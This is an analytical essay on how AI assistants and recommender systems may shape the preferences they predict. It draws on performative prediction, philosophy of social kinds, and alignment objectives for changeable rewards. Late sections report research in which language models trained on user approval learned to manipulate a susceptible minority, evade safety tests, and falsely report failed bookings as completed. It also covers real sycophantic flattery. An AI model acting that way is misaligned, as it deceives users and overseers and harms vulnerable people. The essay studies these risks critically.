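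Perdomo and colleagues' basic theory leaves out lasting changes. It assumes that people respond only to the model now in use, not to earlier ones. When retraining leads to a single stable point, it gets there from any starting model, so an early mistake has no lasting effect. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the response also depend on people's current state, which is closer to the worked example. For assistants, much depends on whether changes in the user outlast the treatment that caused them.

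If the user dislikes being typecast as a cyclist, she may instead move away from the estimate, which makes *a* negative. With *a* = −0.1 and *b* = 0.3, she ends up near 0.37. The assistant's estimate moves there too and is again accurate, so its final accuracy doesn't show which way the assistant pushed her. Friends, work, money and the weather also affect how much someone cycles, and for many users they may matter far more than an assistant.

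Finally, the assistant in the example observes the user's interest directly, whereas real systems record only how people respond to what they were shown. An assistant that never mentions jazz may get no sign that the user would like it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a similar problem, like that of a bank that learns who repays only among the applicants it accepted. The paper shows that retraining on such partial data can mislead the model and undermine the guarantee that it will reach a stable point.

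### Feedback in recommender systems

Researchers have much more evidence about video feeds than about assistants. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a spring 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. It stopped boosting them for each user once one had appeared in that user's feed.

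Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after it ended, their night use was still 3.6% higher. Over those eight weeks, games also took up a 3.9% larger share of their recommendations than of other users' recommendations, and books a 2.4% smaller share.

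Luo and colleagues think the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and related subjects. It rarely showed them such videos, so they had few chances to reveal the interest, and the campaign provided the evidence the platform lacked. If so, the platform discovered an existing preference.

The reminders might instead have acted as advertisements and created the interest. To test this, the researchers separated what the platform recommended from the share of those recommendations that people watched. Recommendations shifted towards categories related to celebrity entertainment. People also watched a larger share of what they were offered, but this increase appeared in almost every category. If the videos had advertised the celebrities, one would expect the increase to be related to them, but there was no significant relationship.

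This is reasonable evidence against simple advertising, but eight weeks of a changed feed could also have changed people's tastes, and the study measured only what they did on the app. The results are also a little odd. Celebrity entertainment's own share of recommendations was only 0.6% higher after the campaign, much less than the increase for games, and the researchers call the effects unusually large for such a small intervention. The study is good evidence that a brief change in what people see can alter their later recommendations, but weaker evidence about whether the people changed.

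Experiments that measured attitudes have found weak effects or none. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people, using videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, participants used a copy of YouTube and chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some participants got two recommendations that took the same side as the previous video, and others got three.

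The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. The share of liberal videos among those people chose rose by 6 percentage points for liberals and fell by 12 for conservatives. Policy attitudes changed significantly in only one of these three experiments, by 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If people had chosen at random, the share of videos they watched from the favoured side would also have been about 12 percentage points higher, because more of those videos were on offer. A recommender that learned from these clicks without correcting for the mix of videos on offer would have estimated that its users had become more partisan, when it had mostly changed their options.

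Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from months of use or on a small, vulnerable group. They also describe a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. In another study they cite, automated accounts with real users' viewing histories switched from extremist to moderate videos, and YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the extremist history, which corresponds to a large *b* in the worked example.

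Simulations can cover much longer periods, but *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that they rely on assumptions that may not hold outside the simulation. A simulation that assumes people come to like whatever they see will produce a loop, so the loop isn't evidence that real people behave that way.

### Whether conversation tightens the loop

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that assistants may have a tighter feedback loop than social media. A feed chooses among existing posts, but an assistant can write a new answer to fit the user's latest objection. It can also learn from users' accounts of their fears and relationships, and ask for more, whereas a feed learns mainly from clicks and viewing times. Memory can carry a mistaken assumption into later conversations. Because people use the same assistant for work, shopping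 and personal problems, an inference from one area can affect its advice in another. They present all this as a hypothesis and don't claim to have measured it.

The hypothesis is plausible, but a tighter loop need not move people further. If conversation doubled both fractions in the worked example, to *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, the user and the estimate would settle sooner, but near 0.59 instead of 0.58. How far the user moves depends on whether conversation increases influence more than correction. It does make correction easier, since the man with the emails can tell the assistant that he isn't anxious, just new to the job. But readers of computer-written personality profiles were slow to correct them. The user would move furthest with an assistant that was very persuasive and rarely revised its notes.

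### Discovered or produced

A company usually can't tell from its ordinary records whether it discovered a preference or produced it. Suppose an assistant gives extra reassurance only to users who ask for four checks in a week, and three months later these users ask for more checks than other people do. They might have done so anyway, or the reassurance might have made them dependent on it. Everyone with that history got the extra reassurance, so the company has no similar users who went without it to compare them with. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that if a person's known characteristics completely determine the prediction about them, the effect of the prediction can't in general be separated from the effect of the characteristics, even with more data of the same kind.

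The company needs similar people who received different predictions, and a record of which prediction each person received. The simplest source is random variation. Assistants may already have some, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two similar conversations could lead to a note about anxiety for one user and not for the other. Sharp cut-offs can also help. If reassurance starts at the fourth check but people's underlying need for it rises gradually, a sudden jump in later requests at the cut-off would suggest that the reassurance had an effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that similar people also receive different predictions when the prediction model is much more complicated than the real relationship between people's characteristics and the outcome.

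The proposed experiment with notes about planning and improvising would create such differences on purpose. In the worked example, this means giving the assistant estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 for two users who both start at 0.5. If the assistant only discovers preferences, *a* is zero, and both estimates move to 0.5. If it also produces them, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, the users end up near 0.58 and 0.42. The estimates end up accurate in both cases, but the users become different from each other only in the second.

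Researchers would have to measure that difference outside the personalized setting. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in what people were offered for a change in what those people wanted, an error a recommender could have made in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The researchers could have both users choose from the same unpersonalized selection, and repeat the test after personalization had been off for some weeks. A difference that remained would be good evidence that personalization had produced a preference, while one that disappeared would suggest a temporary influence.

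Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a prediction affects the outcome but not the information on which the system bases its predictions. For an assistant, this is plausible only near the start. By the third month, the assistant's treatment of the man has affected the emails from which it draws its next inference. Researchers would therefore need records from his first week, or new random variation later on. If their records began in the third month, they would mistake some of the assistant's influence for his original character.

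## How this differs from the ways people shape one another

People grew into other people's descriptions of them long before computers existed. A girl whose family calls her the bossy one may take charge of her brothers more often because everyone expects it, and her parents can be as slow as any AI assistant to revise their opinion of her. This raises the questions of whether Hacking's concept describes what happens between an assistant and its user, and whether an assistant's influence is morally any worse than a family's.

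### Whether a private note is a kind

The kinds of people Hacking described had names that everybody could use, and institutions and experts backed these categories. A user model describes one person and usually has no name, and even that person often doesn't see it.

The argument for applying the concept anyway is that how people are treated can change them even if nobody tells them the label. Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds* calls this "covert" classification. If everyone defers to a man as an expert, he may start to behave like one although nobody has called him knowledgeable. This is the same as Hacking's indirect route, except that in Hacking's examples the family or the officials knew the label, while an assistant may treat someone as anxious without any human knowing it.

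Kőszeghy (2024), in *Mindless Scrolls*, argues that a social kind can exist without people collectively recognising it, though philosophers have often held that such recognition is why money and marriage exist. His counterexample is Google's advertising category "Married". Google infers who belongs in it by comparing people's behaviour with that of users who have said they are married, and it keeps updating the rule as their behaviour changes. If married people often looked up cats, the category could drift towards cat lovers. While Kőszeghy was writing the chapter, Google switched him back and forth between "Married" and "In a Relationship". He counts such categories as social kinds because their members share enough properties to support predictions and because membership has consequences, such as which advertisements they see.

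The difference from older record-keeping may be one of degree, since officials have long sorted people into groups, such as men fit to bear arms. But in 1689 John Locke thought people could not keep a separate category for every particular thing, and companies can now keep something close to a separate category for every customer.

One objection is that a category with one member can't shape people the way Hacking's categories did. He borrowed from Jean-Paul Sartre the example of the *garçon de café*, the Parisian waiter who plays at being a waiter. A man can be that sort of person only where other people understand the role, and Hacking doubted that anyone could manage it in most of Alberta. A note that one user likes reassurance gives him no role that others would recognise. Kőszeghy's own work provides a further objection, since he argues that some algorithmic nudging changes what people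 do without their reflecting on it, as when someone keeps scrolling. Such a person has not come to see himself as anything in particular, so it seems a stretch to say that the algorithm has made him a new kind of person.

These objections apply more strongly to video feeds than to chat assistants. A feed may group people by patterns that match no familiar description, such as having recently bought a novelty sweater, whereas an assistant writes its notes in ordinary words. "Anxious" is a public category with a long history in medicine and self-help, and the assistant learned how to respond to anxious people from what others have written about them. So the file on the man with the emails, though private, puts him in a category that other people also use. "Looping" seems a fair word for what happens to him, even though only his own record changes.

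### Kinds that everyone can name

Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, looks for new kinds of people in public categories such as "virtual therapist", "AI companion" and "AI partner". These are names for systems, but they also create ways to be a person, such as being someone who has an AI partner. In Beyer's account, individuals, communities, institutions and the models' abilities all affect what the categories come to mean.

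Experts already describe people who form relationships with chatbots. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue that regulators, companies and clinicians treat these people as naive, dependent or deluded, often without good grounds. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, many of whom protested. According to Bye and Kuhlmann, commentators took the protests as further signs of unhealthy dependence. Users who dispute the label can therefore seem to confirm it, which makes it hard to escape.

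This classification looks much more like Hacking's case of multiple personality than a private note does. It involves institutions, experts and supposed knowledge, and the people classified can find one another and respond to it. Bye and Kuhlmann side with the users, though they accept that some users come to serious harm. Their argument is about who has the authority to classify, so it leaves open how much the classification changes anyone.

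Public and private labels can also combine. If developers train an assistant to watch for users who are too attached to it, it may become cooler towards a woman who fits that description. She would encounter the public label through a change in how her assistant treats her.

### A classifier that cannot be shamed

Gay activists took control of how they were classified partly by arguing with doctors. In *Making Up a Mimic*, Fellows (2023) doubts that people could do the same with a language model. Fellows calls AI tools "mimics" because they belong to an indifferent kind, like quarks, but their makers have designed them to seem like an interactive one. A model can call someone depressed, but it doesn't know or care what it calls people or what they call it. Fellows concludes that people will find its labels harder to contest and that human looping will slow down.

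For part of the argument, Fellows draws on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who noted that the Black Lives Matter movement had led people to rewrite older Wikipedia articles about police shootings. A model trained on the earlier text would go on repeating the earlier view until its developer paid to retrain it. In Laimann's terms, this would be stabilizing feedback, because people would keep seeing a description they had already outgrown.

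Beyer argues nearly the opposite, that language models participate directly in looping, "as both classified and classifier". They can discuss the categories they use and apply them with some sensitivity to context. Beyer bases this on the models' behavior and its social consequences, and leaves aside whether the models are conscious.

Fellows wrote in 2023, and assistants have since become much better at adjusting. If the man with the emails corrects his assistant, it can change its tone immediately and its notes soon afterwards. Few doctors withdraw a diagnosis that quickly, and the assistant can do this without caring about him.

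But he has corrected only his own record. Gay activists knew that they shared a label, and when they won, the label changed for everybody. A thousand users whose assistants have each noted that they are anxious can't easily learn that they share this label. If the model too readily labels people anxious based on short, worried emails, each user can correct their own record, but the model will keep mislabeling others. Fellows's conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form, because private labels may be easy for individuals to correct but hard for them to contest as a group.

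### Recommendations and the authentic self

Influencing someone is not wrong in itself. In *Recommended Selves*, Étienne Brown (2026) points out that people become who they are partly through the recommendations of others. A mother whose son wants to be an oncologist might ask how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. If the question changes his mind, she has influenced him by helping him know himself.

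Brown judges influence by whether it helps people be authentic. Authenticity has at least two parts. One is acting on desires that people endorse on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a wish to have or act on a certain desire a second-order desire. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't has a first-order desire that conflicts with his second-order one. Another part is self-understanding, because people can't follow their deeper wishes without knowing what they are.

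On the first count, social media feeds do badly. Brown gives a simplified version of the score that a platform might use to rank posts, where *P* is the estimated probability of each event:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Value} = {} & P(\text{like}) + 3P(\text{comment}) + 10P(\text{share}) + 4(\text{expected viewing time}) \\ & - 6P(\text{fake account}) - 7P(\text{low-quality news}) - 10P(\text{clickbait})\end{aligned}$$

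The formula rewards what the user will probably do and penalises some low-quality content, but it has no term for what the user would like to want. The platform records the same twelve seconds whether someone who stops at a video enjoys such videos, thinks them a waste of time, or has looked up to talk to his wife. Many people evidently use their phones more than they want to. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

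On the second count, feeds can help. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Casey Doyle, another philosopher, objects to people relying on algorithms to learn about their own minds. He gives the example of a wristband that infers its wearer's mood from her voice, and argues that if she announces she is angry because of the band's reading, she is no longer making up her own mind. Brown replies that House did make up her own mind, since the recommendations only prompted a question that she answered herself.

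This defence works only if the question is based on something real. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her relatives. But the platform may have chosen the content because she lives in Whitechapel, where many Muslims live. She would then be trying to suppress a conservative side she doesn't have, so Brown wants recommenders to show users which similarities they have used. House's case has the same weakness, though milder, because nobody knows why Netflix chose those series.

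The complaint about second-order desires is weaker for assistants, because users can say what they are trying to become. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler imagines telling ChatGPT that she is working on being a better sister. When she later asks what to do with a free weekend, it might suggest visiting her sister in London. A system that only counted clicks would be unlikely to detect that ambition.

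Osler also makes a good case that AI can aid self-knowledge more generally. Women have used symptom-tracking apps to help their doctors diagnose endometriosis, a painful condition that doctors often miss. A mood record can remind someone who is depressed that her earlier depressions ended, at a time when she can't believe it. People will tell a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to tell a friend, and they may find out what they think by saying them.

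The same features can do harm. Years of gloomy diary entries might make it harder for a woman who has recovered to see herself as a happy person. Osler also worries that users will defer to a chatbot's account of their lives because they experience the chatbot partly as a companion and partly as an impartial instrument. "You were brave" may sound more like a finding when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a friend, who is plainly giving an opinion.

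### Systems that act first

An assistant that acts for its user raises a different concern. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, hold that a self is always forming through its relations with people and things. They say that AI "intercepts" this process when it anticipates something the person would otherwise have begun. A woman who asks Siri when to leave for her next meeting doesn't open her calendar, find the address in an email or look at a map. She saves time and avoids distractions, but takes less part in arranging her own day.

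Schiller and colleagues see two ways better prediction could go wrong. A system might serve people's existing preferences so smoothly that they find it harder to notice they want something else, an outcome they call the "essentialist self 2.0". A system built to hold attention might instead exploit the fact that preferences change by constantly looking for new desires to arouse. They also think that some uncertainty about what comes next is part of freedom, so an assistant that removed most of it would take away something valuable.

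Spouses and secretaries anticipate people too. Schiller and colleagues reply that a human assistant has a position of her own, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to the user's context. This seems overstated, since chatbots have recognisable characters, and their training data and the companies' instructions give them a slant that users didn't choose. But the contrast is important, because a secretary gets tired, has other plans for Friday, and may think her employer is being unreasonable. He has to take account of another person, which users of an AI assistant seldom have to do.

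A third proposal is that people change themselves to suit machines. In the journal AI & Society, Selcen Ozturkcan, Jean-Paul Peronard and Inci Toral-Manson call this "robotoid humanness". Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026) quotes Toral-Manson as saying that "we slowly adjust ourselves to fit what AI can handle." She sees early signs in people who speak differently to voice assistants and applicants who write their CVs for screening software. The three researchers expect people to change faster where AI predicts their choices, writes their emails and dating profiles, or offers affirmation that feels like friendship.

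The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* says the research "has found" this effect, but the paper is theoretical and presents no data. It suggests measuring whether people become clearer, more consistent and more predictable over repeated conversations with AI, and whether the most humanlike systems have the strongest effect.

People have always adapted to whoever processes or assesses them, for example by filling in forms in block capitals or learning what examiners like. Language models may even reduce the pressure to adapt, because they can handle misspellings, half-finished thoughts and changes of subject that older voice assistants could not. The stronger part of the theory is its claim that other people give us "heterogeneous and contestable" evidence about ourselves, while algorithmic feedback is "engineered to converge".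 The proposed experiments could test whether it does converge.

### What human influence already has

Critics of AI's influence mostly point to its scale, uniformity, opacity, commercial aims or lack of disagreement with users. Human influence can have all of these features. AI's commercial aims and lack of disagreement still seem to be a real change from how people influence one another, but its scale, uniformity and opacity matter less than they first appear to.

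Scale affects how widely errors spread, although the man with the emails would be no better off if his were the only assistant in the world. A harsh teacher affects one class at a time, whereas a developer that makes its model slightly quicker to reassure people changes how it treats millions of them on the same day. Schiller and colleagues add that public relations firms have tried for decades to arouse desires, but people had to analyse the audience and write the material. An AI system can do both for each person separately.

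People have long complained that schools, churches and television make people more alike. Fellows recalls that after a film about a patient with three personalities, most newly diagnosed patients also had three. Evidence that chatbots make people describe themselves in more similar ways is still limited. Most people also know others who see them differently, such as a mother, a friend and a manager, and an assistant adds one more opinion. The worry becomes serious if people start asking the assistant the questions they used to ask all the others.

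An assistant's view of a user is in one way less opaque than a person's, because the user can delete "lazy" from an assistant's notes but not from a teacher's mind. But people have long practice in guessing what others think, which they lack with assistants. Brown cites research showing that social media users form theories, often wrong, about how their feeds work. People also misread each other, but they can usually ask what the other person thinks.

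Salespeople and employers also shape people for money, and parents can have selfish motives, as when they push a daughter into law because it reflects well on them. But a company can now take the place of a person's confidant or memory. Osler retells the philosopher Robert Clowes's example of Otto, who has early Alzheimer's disease and uses an app to remember his favourite places in New York. The company changes its subscription plans, and the free version now shows him popular tourist sites instead. A relative who did this for money would be abusing Otto's trust, but the company would consider it a product update. The example is invented, and a company that charges for a good service may have good reason to look after its users' memories, but Otto still depends on a business decision he knows nothing about.

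The clearest advantage friends have over AI assistants, at least the more sycophantic ones, is that they disagree. Osler's sister would agree that Osler was a bossy older sibling, and would doubt her if she claimed to have been a quiet one. A chatbot has no childhood memories of Osler to check her story against. In the worst cases, nothing checks the user's story at all. Jaswant Singh Chail, arrested in 2021 over a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, believed he was a trained assassin, and his AI companion reassured him of his abilities. He was later found to have been suffering from psychosis. Schiller and colleagues think even shame is useful, because people partly learn who they are by seeing themselves through someone else's eyes. Users like chatbots for not judging them, but may lose some of this self-knowledge as a result.

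However, people do not always correct one another honestly. Osler describes families that keep bringing up childhood mistakes, partners who discourage any sign of independence, and groups that leave people no acceptable way to describe themselves. GPT 5.1's results in Jain and colleagues' tests also suggest that flattery is not inherent to AI systems.

The risk therefore depends largely on who else is in the user's life. A woman with a candid sister can enjoy a flattering assistant at little risk. Toral-Manson thinks the people most exposed are those who are lonely, unwell or very young, and they are also the least likely to have someone who will contradict them kindly. Bye and Kuhlmann reply that for some of these people the alternative to talking to an AI is often talking to no one. If so, a good friend is the wrong comparison for them, and the fairer test is whether they understand themselves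 better with the assistant than they would alone.

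## Aligning a system with preferences it helps to shape

Aligning an AI system means getting it to act on people's goals and values. In practice, developers mostly try to find out what people want and train the system to provide it, which makes sense as long as the system doesn't change what they want. If it can, then it could "do what the user wants" in at least two ways. It could satisfy the wants a user already has, or give her wants that are easier to satisfy.

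*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her later one. In a worse version, developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health scored better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is genuinely satisfied, though her earlier self would be horrified.

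*Influenceable preferences* are preferences that the system's actions can change. Recent experiments suggest that chatbots can change people's values, though not always for long. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot moved people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements, and the change was still there 14 days later. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a chatbot that didn't push in any direction shifted people's values about as much as experiments that deliberately target values, but the shift had receded by the next task. Perhaps the first change lasted because the chatbot was persuading people of something, but the two studies also measured different things.

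### A reward function that can change

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed rule, the reward function, gives the step a score. The system's goal is the highest total. Carroll and colleagues let the rule itself change. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, has five parts:

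$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

- 𝒮 is the set of states the world can be in, such as how much of an essay exists. The state at step *t* is *s*ₜ.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the user can be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the user judges things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The user's cognitive state at step *t* is θₜ.
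- 𝒜 is the set of actions open to the system, and *a*ₜ is the one it takes at step *t*.
- 𝒯 gives the probability of each possible next state of the world and of the user, given their current states and the system's action.
- *R*, with θ as a subscript, is the reward function of a user in cognitive state θ. It scores a step on the basis of the old state, the action and the new state.

The transition function 𝒯 includes the system's influence on the user, because what the system does now affects the cognitive state in which the user scores later steps. The same person can score the same step differently in different cognitive states.

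Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every cognitive state the user could reach. Someone then has to decide which of those states to judge the system by, because the mathematics doesn't determine the choice.

### Coaching or taking over

The following example uses invented numbers. A student values writing unaided. Her assistant can coach her, write everything for her, or do nothing, and for simplicity it follows one of these policies for ten weeks. Coaching and doing nothing leave her values as they are. If the assistant writes everything for her, after four weeks she stops caring whether she can write unaided and cares instead about getting finished text quickly. The table shows the score for one week of each policy under each set of values.

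| Policy | Score by her original values | Score by the new values |
|---|---|---|
| Coach | 5 | 3 |
| Take over | 2 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 4 | 1 |

Judged by her initial preferences, ten weeks of coaching score 50 and ten weeks of taking over score 20, so the assistant should coach. The result changes if we judge each policy by the preferences she has at the end of it. Coaching leaves her with her original values, so it still scores 50. Taking over leaves her with the new values, by which the ten weeks score 90, so by this standard the assistant should take over.

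This disagreement would remain even if the assistant knew both sets of the student's values perfectly, because it still might not know which to use. In the cycling example, by contrast, the trouble began with a wrong estimate.

The numbers don't show that her original values are the right ones, because the same numbers fit other stories. Suppose a shopkeeper insists on doing his own accounts, hands them over reluctantly, and after a month can't believe he ever wanted to do them. In this case, many people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, a different story with the same mathematical structure can make objectionable influence look desirable.

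### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give a system. Most of them have this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_\theta(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_\theta(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_\theta(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\big]$$

Here *H* is the number of steps, and 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen under the policy π. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total score. The objectives differ mainly in whose θ they use for scoring.

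| Objective | What the system maximizes | Choice in the example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the user's values at that step | Take over (62 to 50) | Rewards turning users into people who give higher scores |
| Final reward | The score of every step by the user's values at the end | Take over (90 to 50) | Ignores the objections of every earlier self |
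| Initial reward | The score of every step by the user's values at the start | Coach | Can lock in old values, or make the later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The score by the values the user would have had without the system | Coach | Gives up on helping users improve on those values, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided the user's values develop as they would have without the system | Coach | May allow little more than doing nothing |
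| Myopic reward | The current step's score only | Coach | Less capable, and still favours influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | The score by one set of values that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Somebody has to decide which values are correct |
| ParetoUD | An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of values, with no further improvement possible for one set without a loss to another | Coach | Often only inaction qualifies |

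Real-time reward, which judges each outcome by the user's preferences at the time, can favor changing those preferences even though it seems to respect them. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first showing scores minus 100 by his current values, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later showing at plus 100. Over more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences when she makes it.

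Some tests of personalization score an assistant by the user's current preferences. In *HorizonBench* (2026), simulated users' preferences change after events in their lives, and the right answer is the one that fits the latest preference. This scoring makes sense when a new baby or a new job caused the change. But a developer who used it on real users would give an assistant full marks for serving a preference that the assistant itself had produced.

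A good argument for final reward is that people are often better judges of an experience after it is over. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, resembles final reward because people compare answers after reading them. They may then prefer an answer because it flatters them or hides its faults.

The initial-reward objective scores every step by the user's initial values, so changing his values can't change the score. But if a man starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will go on encouraging them, even if he was bound to question them later. This objective can also push people away from the values it uses for scoring. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. If he becomes one, he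 will dislike it. An assistant that follows his initial values would persuade him to become a poet and then keep him one, although each step scores minus 10 by his new values. Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). It works well in the coaching example, where coaching beats doing nothing by both sets of values, and taking over fails because it scores below doing nothing by the student's original values. But suppose coaching scored 0 by the new values, because someone who just wants finished text finds lessons tedious. Then coaching would fail too, and the assistant would have to do nothing because of values the student would hold only if it took over.

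Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. They use toy cases to show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. For simplicity, they also assume that the system knows people's reward functions and how these change, and they give people no direct way to express a preference about being influenced. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people help friends whose values are changing, and usually do so acceptably, without a theory of how to do it.

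Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all compare the system with one that does nothing. For an assistant that someone uses all day, it is hard to define what doing nothing would mean. Without the assistant, the student might have found a tutor, bought her essays or used another company's chatbot. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and treat it as a reason for more caution in such cases.

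### How far ahead the system looks

A system's *optimization horizon* is the number of steps over which it adds up its score. Under real-time reward, coaching the student for *H* weeks scores 5*H*. Taking over scores 2 a week for four weeks and then 9 a week, for a total of 9*H* − 28. Coaching scores higher for horizons of up to six weeks, the two tie at seven, and taking over scores higher from eight. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two sets of values and an irreversible change. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward will favour the change once the horizon is long enough.

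An obvious remedy is to give the system a short planning horizon. This rules out any influence that takes more steps than the system plans for, and makes slow influence less worthwhile because benefits beyond the horizon don't count. But long-term harms don't count either. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose an exaggerated headline that gets a click today, even though it loses the reader's trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A short horizon could also fail to protect the student. If she found it a relief to have her essays written for her, and scored the first week at 6 even by her original values, an assistant with a one-week horizon would take over the writing at once.

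So the horizon can reduce some kinds of influence while encouraging others, and the right length depends on which kind a developer expects.

### Training on users' approval

The DR-MDP examples are thought experiments. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a related worry by training real language models, though on simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Over several rounds, they trained it to produce more of what these users gave a thumbs-up and less of what they gave a thumbs-down.

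In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and approved if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model began to encourage them. Few real users would approve of this, so the researchers then had only 2% of users do so. The model learned to identify these users from cues about their character and gave harmful encouragement mainly to them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. At first the cues were descriptions of a gullible or dependent person, but the result held with other differences too. In terms of the four steps, training had taught the model to infer what sort of user it had and to treat that user accordingly, although nobody had asked it to.

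Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the 2% model from the original. Adding safety examples, even as up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to change the behaviour. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it backfired in a booking task. The model trained without this filter had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking.

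These results are two years old and come from small models, though larger ones, up to Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after such training. No real users took part, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training over longer ones was unstable. The study is good evidence that training on approval can produce selective treatment, but it doesn't show that any company's assistant has learned it.

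Training on real users' approval has since caused at least one public failure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter people excessively. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) recounts that the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". This fits the general worry about training on user approval, but the flattery seems to have been widespread rather than aimed at susceptible users.

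Later work has also weakened the common view that sycophancy comes mainly from training on people's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using the copies their developers had published from each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, they were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

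This counts against Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that sycophancy is to be expected from an objective like final reward. It counts less against Williams and colleagues, because their simulated users rated the model they were talking to, while the three models had learned from prepared comparisons of answers. The example answers that chatbots imitate also often come from other chatbots, so some of the earlier sycophancy may have come indirectly from those chatbots' preference training.

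### Approval on reflection

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers must choose among flawed objectives. One reply is that influence is acceptable if the person would approve of it after careful thought. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options. A nudge passes if the people it affects, given good information and time to reflect, would judge that it left them better off.

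Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains why this test fails when a nudge changes people's values. A government might nudge a man who would rather remain childless into adopting. He bonds with the child and is now delighted. He sincerely approves of the nudge, but only because it gave him the values by which he judges it. The student whose assistant took over would pass the test in the same way.

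Pettigrew gives a counterexample to the idea that asking people both before and after a nudge solves the problem. A man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, his values will change so that he puts parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, so a nudge to adopt passes both checks, yet it takes him from a life he would have valued at 120 to one he values at 12.

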